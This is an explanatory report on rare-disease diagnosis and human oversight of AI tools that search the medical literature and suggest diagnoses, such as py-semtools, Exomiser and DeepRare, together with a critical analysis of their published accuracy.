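# Human oversight of AI in medical diagnosis and treatment, including the search for rare diseases in the scientific literature

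## Rare diseases, AI that reads the literature, and what oversight means

A disease is considered rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people in Europe, or fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Thousands of such diseases exist, most doctors never see most of them, and some patients go years without a correct diagnosis. AI systems can now search millions of medical papers for diseases that match a patient's findings and propose a diagnosis. Human oversight means that a doctor consults, approves or supervises what such a system produces.

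Papers on rare diseases tend to open with the same figures: about 7,000 diseases, 300 million patients and five years to a diagnosis. All three figures have some basis in data but need qualifying.

### How many diseases, how many patients

The most careful recent count comes from Orphanet, a European database that has kept an inventory of rare diseases since 1997. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, counted 6,527 rare diseases in the July 2025 release, about 72% of them genetic. To list a disease, Orphanet requires only that the literature describe a distinct clinical picture in two unrelated people, or in two members of one family if the genetic cause is clear.

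The number of rare diseases depends on when a catalogue counts two similar illnesses as one. Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), an American catalogue of genetic diseases, makes a separate entry for each gene that can produce the same clinical picture, whereas Orphanet groups patients by the clinical picture. *International Cooperation to Enable the Diagnosis of All Rare Genetic Diseases* (Boycott, Rath and colleagues, 2017) reports that in September 2016 OMIM listed 4,550 rare diseases with a single-gene cause and Orphanet listed 3,551. At the top of the range, Haendel and colleagues found 10,393 rare diseases in Mondo, a vocabulary that combines several catalogues. *Phenotypically Similar Rare Disease Identification from an Integrative Knowledge Graph* cites their count as an example of how hard it is to count rare diseases. "About 7,000" is a fair round number given these differences.

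The figure of 300 million patients comes from Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*. They used Orphanet data from October 2018 to add up the prevalence of 3,585 diseases (the share of the population living with each disease at a given moment). The total was 3.5 to 5.9% of the population, or 263 to 446 million people worldwide. They call this estimate conservative because they left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, and had no usable figure for about a third of the remaining diseases. They traced an older claim, that rare diseases affect 6 to 8% of people, to American publications from around 1990 that gave no supporting analysis. Lucano and colleagues now cite a range of 329 to 624 million. The 300 million figure is toward the low end of the 2019 range and below the newer one.

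Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 84.5% of the rare diseases they analysed affect fewer than one person in a million. The 149 most common account for about 80% of all patients, and the 390 most common for more than 98%. For 2,840 of the others, the database held only published cases, about 31 per disease on average. Published cases surely undercount patients, so the rarer diseases must account for somewhat more than the remaining 2%. Still, a diagnostic tool that handled only those 390 diseases well would serve the great majority of patients, though doctors are least likely to recognise the thousands of other diseases unaided. A literature search has the most to add for each patient it helps with one of those rarer diseases.

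### How long a diagnosis takes

In 2022 EURORDIS, a European federation of patient organisations, surveyed people with rare diseases and their families online. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers for 6,507 patients in Europe who had a confirmed diagnosis. The mean time from first symptom to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, but the median was about nine months. Just over half of the patients were diagnosed within a year, while a quarter waited five years or more, and those long waits raised the mean far above the median.

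Most of the delay came after patients had reached a doctor. About five months passed before the first medical contact, then 4.3 years on average before the diagnosis. About 22% of patients consulted at least eight health professionals. 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, though Faye and colleagues defined this broadly to include symptoms that doctors neglected or attributed to psychological causes.

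Diagnostic delay varies across registries. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases* (Benito-Lozano, López-Villalba and colleagues, 2022) used a Spanish registry whose staff check each diagnosis against clinical reports. Among 3,304 patients, the mean delay was 6.18 years and the median was two; 56% waited more than a year, and 21% more than ten. In southern Italy, *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* gives a mean of 3.4 years for 7,909 patients. For Germany, *KLINSE*, a paper on an information service for rare diseases, cites 4.5 years for children and 8.2 for adults. Five years is therefore a reasonable average across countries, but it poorly describes the typical patient's wait.

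Selection distorts these figures in both directions. The European survey and the Spanish registry study counted only people who had eventually received a diagnosis, which leaves out everyone still searching. But an online survey that recruits through patient organisations and Facebook may attract people with unusually hard histories. Benito-Lozano and colleagues found that 74% of patients whose symptoms began in 1979 or earlier had waited more than a year, against 40% of those whose symptoms began in 2010 or later. Some of that fall is probably real, but the data exclude anyone who, for example, fell ill in 2015 and still had no diagnosis in January 2022.

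### Why one doctor cannot hold the knowledge

A family doctor with 2,000 patients would have, on average, one patient with a disease right at the European threshold for rarity. A disease that affects one person in a million would appear, on average, once across 500 such practices. Doctors cannot learn to recognise a disease that rare from experience, so they have to rely on reading.

PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, held more than 34 million records when Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described it in *RDBridge*. Its largest component grows by about a million articles a year, according to *Automatic Classification and Visualization of Text Data on Rare Diseases*. But there may be very little to read about any single rare disease. In *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined 5,257 rare diseases other than cancers. They found publications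 but no clinical trial for half of the diseases, and the median disease in that half had 54 papers. A doctor may therefore need to find a few dozen articles among tens of millions. Faviez, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, also cite a report in which 40% of general practitioners and 24% of specialists had no time to work on diagnosing rare diseases.

Ignorance of the rarest diseases does not explain the whole delay, though. Faye and colleagues found no significant difference in waiting time between diseases above and below a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. Doctors may already be unfamiliar with diseases well above that prevalence, or much of the delay may have other causes. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* summarises work on 324 patients in Galicia, Spain, in which doctors' lack of knowledge was the main factor, followed by the absence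 of specialist centres and limited access to genetic testing. A system that reads papers can help with the lack of knowledge, but it cannot provide specialist centres or genetic tests.

The literature also keeps changing, though by less than a popular figure suggests. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* that 260 to 280 new diseases appear each year. That figure probably comes from Boycott and colleagues, who reported yearly averages of 259 in OMIM and 281 in Orphanet for 2012 to 2015. Those averages count discoveries that link a gene to a disease. Of OMIM's 259, 157 involved a gene not previously tied to any disease, and 102 involved a gene already tied to a different one. Some of these discoveries explain illnesses that doctors had described years earlier, so not all of the diseases counted are new to medicine.

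A doctor's training goes out of date even though the pace of discovery has slowed. In *GPAD*, Rahit, Avramovic and colleagues (2024) found a substantial decline in gene–disease discoveries between 2017 and 2022. Orphanet's total still rose from 6,172 diseases in October 2018 to 6,527 in July 2025, a net gain of about 50 a year after mergers and removals. Researchers also tie known genes to second diseases, so a test result that meant nothing for a patient five years ago can now explain their illness.

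### The terms, with one disease as an example

Atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome is a rare genetic disease in which clots form in small blood vessels. The patient's red blood cells break down, the platelet count falls and the kidneys suddenly fail. The patient's symptoms, signs and test findings together are called the phenotype. Doctors and programs can record them using the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary that ranges from general terms to specific ones.

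A variant is a place where the patient's DNA differs from the reference sequence. Everyone carries many, and most are harmless. In this disease, the body doesn't properly control complement, a part of the immune system, so a geneticist would look for harmful variants in the genes that regulate it. Before the result arrives, the doctor works from a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings. Doctors won't test for a rare disease that never makes the list, and a literature search can help mainly by adding it.

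Literature mining is the automatic extraction or retrieval of facts from large collections of papers. It can cover far more papers than a person could read, but it makes mistakes a human reader would not. Xing and colleagues' program extracted 11,704 supposed rare diseases from the literature. They could match 4,145 of these to OMIM, and they write that such tools cannot replace manual collection. Rahit and colleagues' program at first credited many gene discoveries to the paper that had described the patients instead of the later one that had found the gene. People who read the texts independently caught the error.

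A language model is an AI system trained on text. It can read case notes and papers and write an answer, but it can also write a fluent statement that no source supports, called a hallucination.

### From catalogues to language models

The first diagnostic aids were catalogues. The geneticist Victor McKusick published *Mendelian Inheritance in Man* as a book in 1966, and it became the searchable database OMIM in 1987. Later programs automated some of the searching. PubCaseFinder searches published case reports, PhenoBrain matches a patient's phenotype to diseases, and Exomiser uses the patient's DNA as well as the phenotype. Faviez and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of diagnostic aids published between 2009 and 2019, more than half of them from 2016 onwards. Of the 61 that dealt with diagnosis after birth, 29 covered a single disease and only 17 covered the whole range of rare or genetic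 diseases. All 17 used phenotype terms. Developers had tested their tools in such different ways that the reviewers could hardly compare the results.

Language models then took over part of the work. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues compared the older programs with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They also presented DeepRare, an agentic system, meaning a language model that plans steps and calls tools such as a literature search before it answers. The *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, appeared in February 2026. While the older programs mostly returned a ranked list of disease names, the newer systems attach a written argument with references, which the doctor can check but may also be persuaded by.

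### Three forms of oversight

The phrase "a doctor stays in charge" can describe quite different arrangements. Asking what happens if the doctor does nothing helps to tell them apart.

Suppose a hospital has a program that searches new papers for diseases matching its undiagnosed patients. In the arrangement that gives the program the smallest role, a geneticist reviewing a patient's file can consult it as she would a textbook. She has to reach the diagnosis herself, and the program's errors matter only if she adopts them. The program has no effect unless she consults it, so patients whose files nobody reopens don't benefit.

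The hospital could instead have the program draft a report that names a suspected disease, which the geneticist must approve before anyone tells the family. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, meaning that the output takes effect only after a person has reviewed or approved it. More patients get a second look, but the geneticist now judges the program's suggested diagnosis instead of working one out herself.

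The program could also act alone, ordering the confirming test and writing to the family. The geneticist then supervises, perhaps by reading a sample of cases each month, and can stop the program or reverse what it has done. If she does nothing, the program carries on. She monitors its overall record rather than each case, so an error can reach the patient before she sees it.

DeepRare's developers offer it to physicians as a "copilot", which nominally makes it a reference tool. But a hurried doctor can open it before thinking about the case and copy its top suggestion into the notes, which amounts to approving an output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a move from decision-maker to AI reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter". It warns that this arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do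 not always do. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Another is that reviewers grow less watchful when a tool is rarely wrong, so they may check a more accurate tool less carefully.

Two separate arguments support the claim that AI may find the disease, but a doctor must confirm it and fit the treatment to the person. The first is that a doctor's check catches errors that would otherwise reach the patient. Researchers can measure this, and it may be true for some steps, such as interpreting a genetic result, but not for others, such as searching the literature. The second is that someone has to answer for the decision and find out what the patient wants, and a more accurate system would not by itself remove that need.

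## Describing the patient and searching the literature for matches

Most people who see a doctor have a common illness, so the doctor needs some reason to suspect a rare one before searching the literature.

### Signs that should prompt a search

Problems in several organs at once are the most familiar reason to suspect a rare disease. *A quantitative and qualitative analysis of patient group narratives* identifies seven red flags from questionnaire answers, including the involvement of three or more body systems, a family pattern of inheritance, and symptoms that continue from childhood into adulthood. *Common features of rare disease patients in the emergency department*, a review of 18 studies, adds repeated visits with the same symptoms and routine tests that come back normal. Some rare diseases don't show all of these signs. Thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare clotting disease,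 causes severely abnormal blood counts, and patients with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis tended to have no affected relatives.

Some flags don't depend on a doctor's suspicion. *Surfacing undiagnosed disease* arranges them by stage of life, and a computer could count several of them from administrative records, such as long hospital stays or appointments with many kinds of specialist. Individual specialties have their own lists. For rheumatologists, *Rare diseases* lists unusual recurrent infections and severe autoimmunity at any age, among others. The questionnaire and the emergency review both started from patients with rare diseases, so they can't show how often the same signs occur in people with common diseases. A hospital that searched the literature for every child with frequent appointments would probably run many useless searches.

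Seizures during fever are common and usually harmless in small children, but they can also be the first sign of Dravet syndrome, a genetic epilepsy that begins in the first year of life. In *Improving early diagnosis of rare diseases using Natural Language Processing*, Lo Barco, Kuchenbuch and colleagues (2021) used a program to analyze hospital notes from before the age of two for 51 children with Dravet syndrome and a comparison group of 53 with ordinary febrile seizures. The children with Dravet syndrome had their first seizure at 5.5 months on average, against 12.4 months for the others. Their notes mentioned prolonged seizures more often (31% against 15%), and only their notes mentioned regression, the loss of skills already learned (16%). Seizures in Dravet syndrome often resist drugs from the second year of life, so failed treatment is another clue.

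But doctors had suspected or confirmed Dravet syndrome in 36 of the 51 children before they turned two. The notes mentioned prolonged seizures for 15 of those 36, but for only one of the other 15 children. Perhaps the unsuspected children had milder symptoms at first, or doctors who suspected the disease asked more questions and wrote more down. Either way, a program reading the notes would have had less information about the unsuspected children, who most needed its help.

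### From notes to HPO terms

Once a doctor suspects a rare disease, the patient's findings have to be recorded in a form that a program can compare, such as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). The HPO had more than 13,000 terms in April 2023, with over 156,000 links between terms and diseases, according to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. Each term points to the more general terms it falls under. For example, a focal seizure is a kind of seizure, which is a kind of nervous system abnormality. This lets a program recognise that a patient with focal seizures partly matches a paper that only mentions seizures.

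Coding by hand means reading the notes and choosing terms, and practice varies. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American group of hospitals that takes patients who remain undiagnosed after earlier investigation. Its clinicians chose a median of 15 terms per patient, according to Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*. Site medians ranged from 7 in Utah to 22 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sites see different patients, but coding habits very likely explain some of that gap.

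Shyr and colleagues built a system, RARE-PHENIX, that does the coding in three steps. First, a language model marks the phrases in the notes that describe a finding. The system then looks up the ten HPO terms closest in meaning to each phrase, and a language model picks the best one or returns "none". This step prevents the model from generating terms that don't exist. Finally, a ranking model puts the more informative terms first, because a long list of true but common complaints does little to narrow the diagnosis.

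They tested it on 143 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, whose records held 16,357 notes, and compared its output with the terms that clinicians had chosen. The best results came from LLaMA-2-70b, an open model from 2023 that newer models have since surpassed. After the first two steps, it had found 71% of the clinicians' terms, but only 43% of the terms it listed matched theirs. The ranking step raised the share of matches among the first ten terms by 11 to 14 percentage points compared with a random order. Some of the extra terms were probably correct, since clinicians leave out unhelpful findings such as nausea, and Shyr and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' lists may be incomplete.

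Missed terms matter more for a search. Shyr and colleagues reviewed 271 of them and attributed 97% to the way doctors write notes and 3% to true extraction errors. This seems to understate the system's errors. In one example, the notes said "both feet appear to be small" and the system failed to produce the HPO term "short foot", which a geneticist would easily have done. Other missed terms were examination findings that nobody had written down. No program can extract those, so the doctor who examined the patient has to add them.

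Programs also attach labels where they don't belong. Taboada, Rodríguez and colleagues (2014), in *Automated semantic annotation of rare disease cases*, worked on cerebrotendinous xanthomatosis, a disease in which fatty substances build up in the brain and tendons. Their program recorded the finding "xanthomatosis" whenever the name of the disease appeared. Two neurologists spotted the mistake and the team wrote a filter for it, but such a filter works for only one disease.

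Having a doctor review the suggested terms looks practical at this step. A quarter of the Vanderbilt patients had more than 113 notes, but checking 20 or 30 terms takes minutes. Longer lists brought little benefit, because the balance between terms found and surplus terms levelled off at around 30 to 40 terms. Shyr and colleagues did not measure whether such a review improves the eventual diagnosis, and they call for prospective studies of the system's effect on diagnosis and workload.

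### What coding loses

Even a perfect list of terms leaves out some of the information in a patient's record. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, trained RareSeek-R1, a language model based on a version of DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on 4,306 hospital records. It ranked the right disease first in 68% of cases when given the full record, but in 19% when given only the HPO terms that another program had extracted from the same records.

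They then checked which of the features cited in the reasoning behind the correct diagnoses had an HPO equivalent. For the median patient, 23% of the features had none. Imaging results made up the largest share of these (26.5%), followed by treatments and procedures (23%), pathology results (about 7%) and exposures or lifestyle (about 5%). In several childhood cancers, the share of features without an equivalent averaged over 40%. HPO terms also largely leave out the order of events and the patient's response to treatment.

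The fall from 68% to 19% may overstate the effect of coding itself, because all these patients had a confirmed diagnosis and a record can reveal it. Yang and colleagues mention the drug sildenafil as a clue to pulmonary arterial hypertension, but a doctor who prescribes it for that purpose already suspects the disease. About 8% of the features without an HPO equivalent were genetic or molecular test results.

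The other reason is that the extracted lists contained many irrelevant terms. When Yang and colleagues kept only the terms that match the confirmed disease, RareSeek-R1 placed that disease among its first five suggestions in 72 to 73% of the records with at least two such terms, compared with 82 to 84% when it used the full text. Removing the irrelevant terms therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost by using lists for these patients. But nobody can filter a list this way before knowing the diagnosis, and 55% of the records had at most one matching term.

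### How a search finds papers

The simplest search looks for papers that contain the same words as the query. Taboada and colleagues searched PubMed for cerebrotendinous xanthomatosis together with "intellectual disability" and got 27 abstracts. The search missed at least four relevant papers because they used phrases such as "low intelligence" or "mental deficiency", which is a serious loss for a disease with a few dozen papers. A search for the same disease with "epilepsy" missed a report of two siblings with "febrile convulsions". These searches are more than ten years old, but any search that depends on shared words has the same weakness.

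*A text mining and ontology-based approach using phenotypes to obtain relevant literature* (Pérez-García, García-Criado and colleagues, August 2026) describes py-semtools, a program that contains both the older and the newer methods. Its keyword methods rank papers by how often they contain a search word, and give more weight to words that few papers contain. One of them, BM25, also keeps a paper from ranking higher merely because it is long or repeats a word many times.

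Text embeddings can match synonyms. A model turns each passage into a list of numbers (768 here), and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program treats each list as a direction in space and measures the angle between two of them. "Low intelligence" and "intellectual disability" share no words but should point in nearly the same direction. Py-semtools splits every paper into short passages, compares each with every HPO term for an abnormality, and labels the paper with the terms that score at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Raising this threshold would reduce false labels but miss more findings.

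This method is fast because the model processes each passage separately, but it loses some nuance. Pérez-García and colleagues point out that language models are often insensitive to negation, so "no seizures" may be scored as similar to "seizures". Re-ranking partly addresses this. A second model processes the HPO term and the passage together, compares them word by word, and reorders the first model's matches. Re-ranking gave the best results in nearly all of their tests but took about five times as long, and they left it out when they processed all of PubMed. They also tried a full language model, the small 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It did about as well as embeddings with re-ranking but took nearly 3,000 times as long as embeddings alone.

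After this labelling, each paper has a profile of HPO terms, just as the patient does. The last step is to compare the patient's profile with each paper's and list the most similar papers first. Since the comparison uses only findings, it can find a paper on a disease the doctor has never heard of.

### How much each finding counts

Matching on a rare finding should count for more than matching on a common one. The usual measure is information content:

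IC(t) = −ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of diseases that have the term t. A finding present in 10% of diseases scores 2.3, and each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2.3, so a finding present in 1% scores 4.6 and one present in 0.1% scores 6.9. Shyr and colleagues use the same quantity to help rank terms.

In an invented example, a patient has seizures (present in 10% of diseases), childhood cataracts (1%) and fatty deposits in the tendons (0.1%). Disease A causes seizures and tendon deposits, and disease B causes seizures and cataracts. The simplest way to score a disease is to add up the information content of the findings it shares with the patient.

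| Findings the doctor enters | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures, cataracts, tendon deposits | 2.3 + 6.9 = 9.2 | 2.3 + 4.6 = 6.9 |
| Tendon deposits omitted | 2.3 | 2.3 + 4.6 = 6.9 |
| All three, plus hearing loss entered by mistake (1%, typical of B) | 2.3 + 6.9 = 9.2 | 2.3 + 4.6 + 4.6 = 11.5 |

Disease A ranks first when the description is correct. If the doctor never examines the tendons, or enters a hearing loss the patient doesn't have, disease B ranks above it. Errors in the findings that best distinguish diseases distort the ranking most.

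If findings occurred independently, a total score of 9.2 would mean that about one disease in 10,000 has both seizures and tendon deposits. Real findings tend to occur together, so adding their scores exaggerates the evidence. For example, four closely related facial features in a child are weaker evidence than four independent findings.

Real programs also give partial scores to related terms. Py-semtools compares two terms by finding the most informative term that covers both. It doubles that term's information content, subtracts the smaller of the two terms' own values, and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides by the largest value in the HPO to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If "seizure" has a value of 2.3 and "focal seizure" 4.6, a patient with focal seizures matches a paper on seizures with a score of 2 × 2.3 − 2.3 = 2.3 before that division, the same as if both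 had said "seizure". Two different kinds of seizure, each with a value of 4.6 and with only "seizure" in common, score 2 × 2.3 − 4.6 = 0. An overly general term therefore lowers the score less than a wrong specific one, which suggests that a doctor who is unsure of the exact finding should enter the general term.

### How well py-semtools finds the right papers

Pérez-García and colleagues tested the program on sets of papers already linked to known diseases, mixed with random papers. One test used 1,420 real patients whose findings other researchers had coded from published reports, and the program had to find the report each patient came from. It performed best when it used full texts and embeddings without re-ranking, placing the right paper in the top 10% of the list for 95% of patients.

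A ranking in the top 10% is less impressive than it sounds, because the collections in these tests ranged from 560 to 20,220 documents, so the top 10% could be anything from 56 papers to about 2,000. The coded findings also came from the same papers that the program had to find, and the set excluded patients with fewer than seven findings. A new patient, described by a different doctor in different words, would be harder to match.

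For two genetic epilepsies, the right paper ranked higher when patients had more coded terms, and the disease stood out clearly when they had more than about 10 to 15 terms. An inherited form of blindness didn't show this pattern, probably because its eye findings are so specific that a few are enough.

The team's main clinical example was the RASopathies, a family of genetic syndromes that disturb the same signalling pathway in cells. Doctors find them hard to tell apart because they cause overlapping combinations of heart defects, skin changes and distinctive faces. For each of five syndromes, the team used the textbook profile to rank papers that experts had listed as relevant, mixed with a hundred times as many random papers. With full texts, the typical relevant paper ranked between roughly 7th and 55th out of about 12,400. With abstracts alone, it ranked between roughly 2,200th and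 4,000th out of about 50,000. Only the full-text search placed the typical relevant paper high enough that a doctor might read it.

Abstracts do much worse because they contain few findings, with a median of 2 terms compared with 12 in a full article. However, the program could obtain only 5.8 million full articles, compared with 25.3 million abstracts. The full articles also tend to be newer, with a median publication year of 2020, compared with 2011 for the abstracts. An old case report, which may be the only published account of a very rare disease, is often available to the program only as an abstract.

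This test shows that the program can pick out RASopathy papers from a random sample of medical papers. It is weaker evidence that it can tell one RASopathy from another, or handle a patient who lacks the textbook features. One paper reached the top 50 for Noonan syndrome, one of the five, although it reviewed a series of neurogenetic disorders. The program had pooled the findings of every disease in the paper, and a paper that mentions enough findings will match almost any patient. A person has to open the paper to see why it ranked so high.

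A doctor also cannot conclude much from an empty result. The team downloaded its papers in April and May 2024, so a disease first described in 2025 would be missing from that index. Their public website searches a simplified index to stay within a 15-second limit, and in their own test it retrieved only about 5% of the experts' RASopathy papers. The full program does better but requires technical skill to install and computing power to run.

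### Adding the patient's DNA

Exomiser uses the same kind of profile comparison but starts from a sequenced genome or exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins. It first discards variants that are common in the population or don't fit the expected pattern of inheritance, and scores the rest by how rare they are and how likely they are to damage a gene. It also scores how closely the patient's HPO terms match the findings linked to each gene, both in human diseases and in animals, such as mice, in which researchers have disrupted the gene. It then combines the two scores to rank the genes, so a gene ranks higher if it both carries a suspicious variant and fits the symptoms than if it does only one of these.

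Clinical findings and genetic variants each make up for some of the other's weakness as evidence. Yang and colleagues ran Exomiser on 147 patients, and it ranked the right disease first for 13% of them using findings alone and for 41% when variants were added. The sample is small, but the improvement is expected. Whether a particular variant is harmful is a separate judgement.

Exomiser also performs worse when a patient's description includes many irrelevant findings. In the larger set of hospital records, Yang and colleagues looked at the 263 patients who had more than four findings that matched their disease. On average, only about 14% of the terms in these patients' lists matched. Given every term the extraction program had found, Exomiser placed the right disease among its first five for only 13% of the patients. After the team removed the terms that didn't match, this rose to 43%.

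### Databases built by text mining

All these comparisons require a record of which findings and genes go with which disease. Human curators have compiled much of that record, and text mining could speed up the work. Pérez-García and colleagues describe PubTator 3, which marks six kinds of things in papers (genes, diseases, chemicals, variants, species and cell lines) and identifies twelve types of relation between them. A researcher can enter a gene and a disease and get the papers that connect the two.

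RDBridge, the database that Xing and colleagues built, does something similar for rare diseases alone. Few texts exist in which experts have marked the rare diseases for a program to learn from. Xing and colleagues therefore started with disease names that matched OMIM, trained a model to recognise paragraphs about rare diseases, and used those paragraphs to train the program that extracts the names. Their method found 3,153 links between diseases and genes and 3,791 between diseases and biological pathways. It based the pathway links only on the two names appearing in the same sentence, so even a sentence that reports no connection between them would produce a link.

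In *Utilization of Electronic Medical Records and Biomedical Literature to Support the Diagnosis*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested such links in a Mayo Clinic program that suggested diagnoses by comparing patients with each other. Adding links between findings and rare diseases from PubMed abstracts raised the number of rare diseases covered from 1,074 to 1,634, but it also raised the average error with one of their two ways of choosing similar patients. Keeping only links that already appeared in the clinic's own records reduced the noise, but coverage fell back to 1,074 because this removed the diseases the clinic had never seen, which were the reason for consulting the literature.

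### What to check before searching

A search program returns a ranked list even when the doctor has described the patient incorrectly, and the list contains no sign of the error. The doctor who examined the patient is best placed to catch such errors, and it is easiest to do so before the search.

A finding may be missing from the patient's profile because the doctor looked for it and it wasn't there, or because nobody looked. Its absence is evidence against some diseases only if the doctor looked. Lo Barco and colleagues excluded negated findings from their analysis, along with findings that belonged to relatives. Excluding negated findings stops "no ataxia" from counting as ataxia, but it also discards the useful fact that the patient doesn't have ataxia. A doctor can note important negatives separately and use them to rule out diseases when the search results come back.

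Py-semtools can help find gaps in the patient's profile by listing findings that are frequent in the best-matching papers but unlike anything in the profile. Pérez-García and colleagues show this for a child with a genetic epilepsy who had only five coded terms. The paper the case came from was more than a hundred places down the list of matches. The four most frequent missing findings were all forms of low muscle tone, which is fairly common in that disease and easy to check for. Other suggestions, such as a malformed larynx, probably came from papers on different syndromes. The doctor can use the suggestions to decide what to check, but adding one to the profile without examining the patient would only make the match look stronger than it is.

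The time course is worth checking because a plain list of terms doesn't show the order in which symptoms appeared. A child who developed normally until seizures began and a child who developed slowly from birth may be given the same terms, although their likely diagnoses differ. The HPO has terms for age of onset and for the loss of skills, but someone has to enter them. If the tool accepts free text, the doctor can write the history in sequence, with the age at each event and the response to each treatment.

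Finally, the doctor should remove details that identify the patient, such as name, address, record number and date of birth, which the search doesn't need. Ages can replace dates and still show the time course. Even then, an unusual set of findings combined with an age and a town could identify a single family.

Privacy conflicts with accuracy here, because the full notes that help a language model most also reveal the most about the patient. Shyr and colleagues kept the notes in secure systems that their institutions had approved, including a protected version of ChatGPT-4o. Open models and py-semtools can run on a hospital's own computers, though the models that performed best for Shyr and colleagues were large, and a small hospital may struggle to run them. A doctor with neither option can still search with a short list of HPO terms, which reveals less but leaves out the imaging, the pathology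 and most of the history.

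## Language models that propose rare diagnoses, and how often they are right

A search program such as py-semtools returns papers, and the doctor has to work out what they mean for the patient. Systems built on language models name the diseases the patient is most likely to have. Their published accuracy ranges from about 10% to nearly 80%, depending mostly on which patients the researchers chose and what patient information they gave the system.

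### One patient's route through DeepRare

DeepRare, the agentic system that Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, runs by default on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. Their paper shows part of DeepRare's answer for a patient whose blood was too acidic and contained too much ammonia and methylmalonic acid. The patient had been severely ill from an early age, with intellectual disability, delayed motor development and low muscle tone.

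DeepRare accepts free text, HPO terms, a file of DNA variants, or any combination. A language model picks out the findings in free text, and a second model matches each one to the nearest HPO term and drops any without a close match. Physicians checked this step on 366 records and judged the result incorrect in 13%. In the web version, the doctor can correct the terms before the search begins.

The system then queries web search engines, PubMed, Orphanet and OMIM, and a smaller language model summarises the pages it finds. It also looks for patients with similar findings in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, most of them from published papers and 4,845 from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, where some of the team work. It runs the older programs PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, and separately prompts a language model for five possible diagnoses. DeepSeek-V3 combines all this into a list of five candidate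 diagnoses. If the doctor has supplied DNA data, Exomiser ranks the variants, and DeepSeek-V3 revises the list with instructions to give Exomiser's results priority.

DeepRare then checks its own candidates by looking up each disease and prompting DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether it is the correct diagnosis for the patient. If none passes, the system widens the search and starts again, repeating this until at least one does. DeepRare therefore can't return the result that a patient doesn't have a rare disease. Its instructions also require every diagnosis on the list to be rare.

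DeepRare's first suggestion for the patient in the example was a form of methylmalonic acidaemia that responds to vitamin B12. Methylmalonic acidaemia is an inherited disease in which the body can't fully break down certain proteins and fats. The answer cited an Orphanet page, an OMIM entry and a similar patient from the case bank. But the patient's findings already included "methylmalonic acidaemia", so DeepRare only suggested a subtype. Its second suggestion, methylmalonic acidaemia in general, fitted the same findings, and a doctor would still have to test whether the vitamin helps.

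Before DeepRare shows its answer, a program checks that each link opens, which doesn't establish that the page supports the diagnosis. Ten specialists therefore reviewed the references for 180 cases, with three specialists on each case. On average they judged 95.4% of the references reliable and relevant to the diagnosis DeepRare had given. The rest included invented web addresses and sources on the wrong disease. The *Nature* abstract describes the 95.4% as agreement with the system's reasoning. This overstates the result, because the specialists were asked only about the references, which can be genuine and relevant to a diagnosis that is wrong.

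### Results on 6,401 cases

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,401 cases from eight collections, giving it the patients' findings but no DNA data. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the confirmed diagnosis. The table compares DeepRare with DeepSeek-V3 working without the tools.

| Collection | Cases | Source | DeepSeek-V3 alone, top-1 | DeepRare, top-1 | DeepRare, top-5 |
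|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker Exchange | 40 | Published papers | 5% | 70% | 78% |
| LIRICAL | 370 | Published papers | 33% | 56% | 68% |
| DDD | 2,283 | Gene–disease database | 34% | 43% | 57% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | Reports uploaded by researchers | 40% | 73% | 85% |
| MyGene2 | 146 | Reports uploaded by patients | 21% | 73% | 76% |
| HMS | 88 | Outpatient clinic, Hannover | 42% | 57% | 71% |
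| MIMIC-IV-Rare | 1,875 | Hospital, Boston | 15% | 29% | 39% |
| Xinhua | 975 | Hospital, Shanghai | 42% | 58% | 74% |

The tools improved the result on every collection. Zhao and colleagues emphasise a top-1 recall of 57%, which is the unweighted average across the seven public collections, so the 40 Matchmaker Exchange cases count as much as the 1,875 from Boston. If every case counts equally, DeepRare's top-1 recall on those collections is about 44%, and its lead over the best competing method falls from 24 percentage points to 15.

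The 2,283 DDD entries, more than a third of the 6,401 cases, may not be individual patients. They come from a database that links genes to diseases and lists the associated findings, and they cover 2,150 different diseases, so they look more like textbook descriptions than medical records. The hospital collections are a better guide to practice, but DeepRare's results vary widely between them. The Boston records contain surgical complications and other findings unrelated to the rare disease, which may partly explain why DeepRare did only half as well there as in Shanghai.

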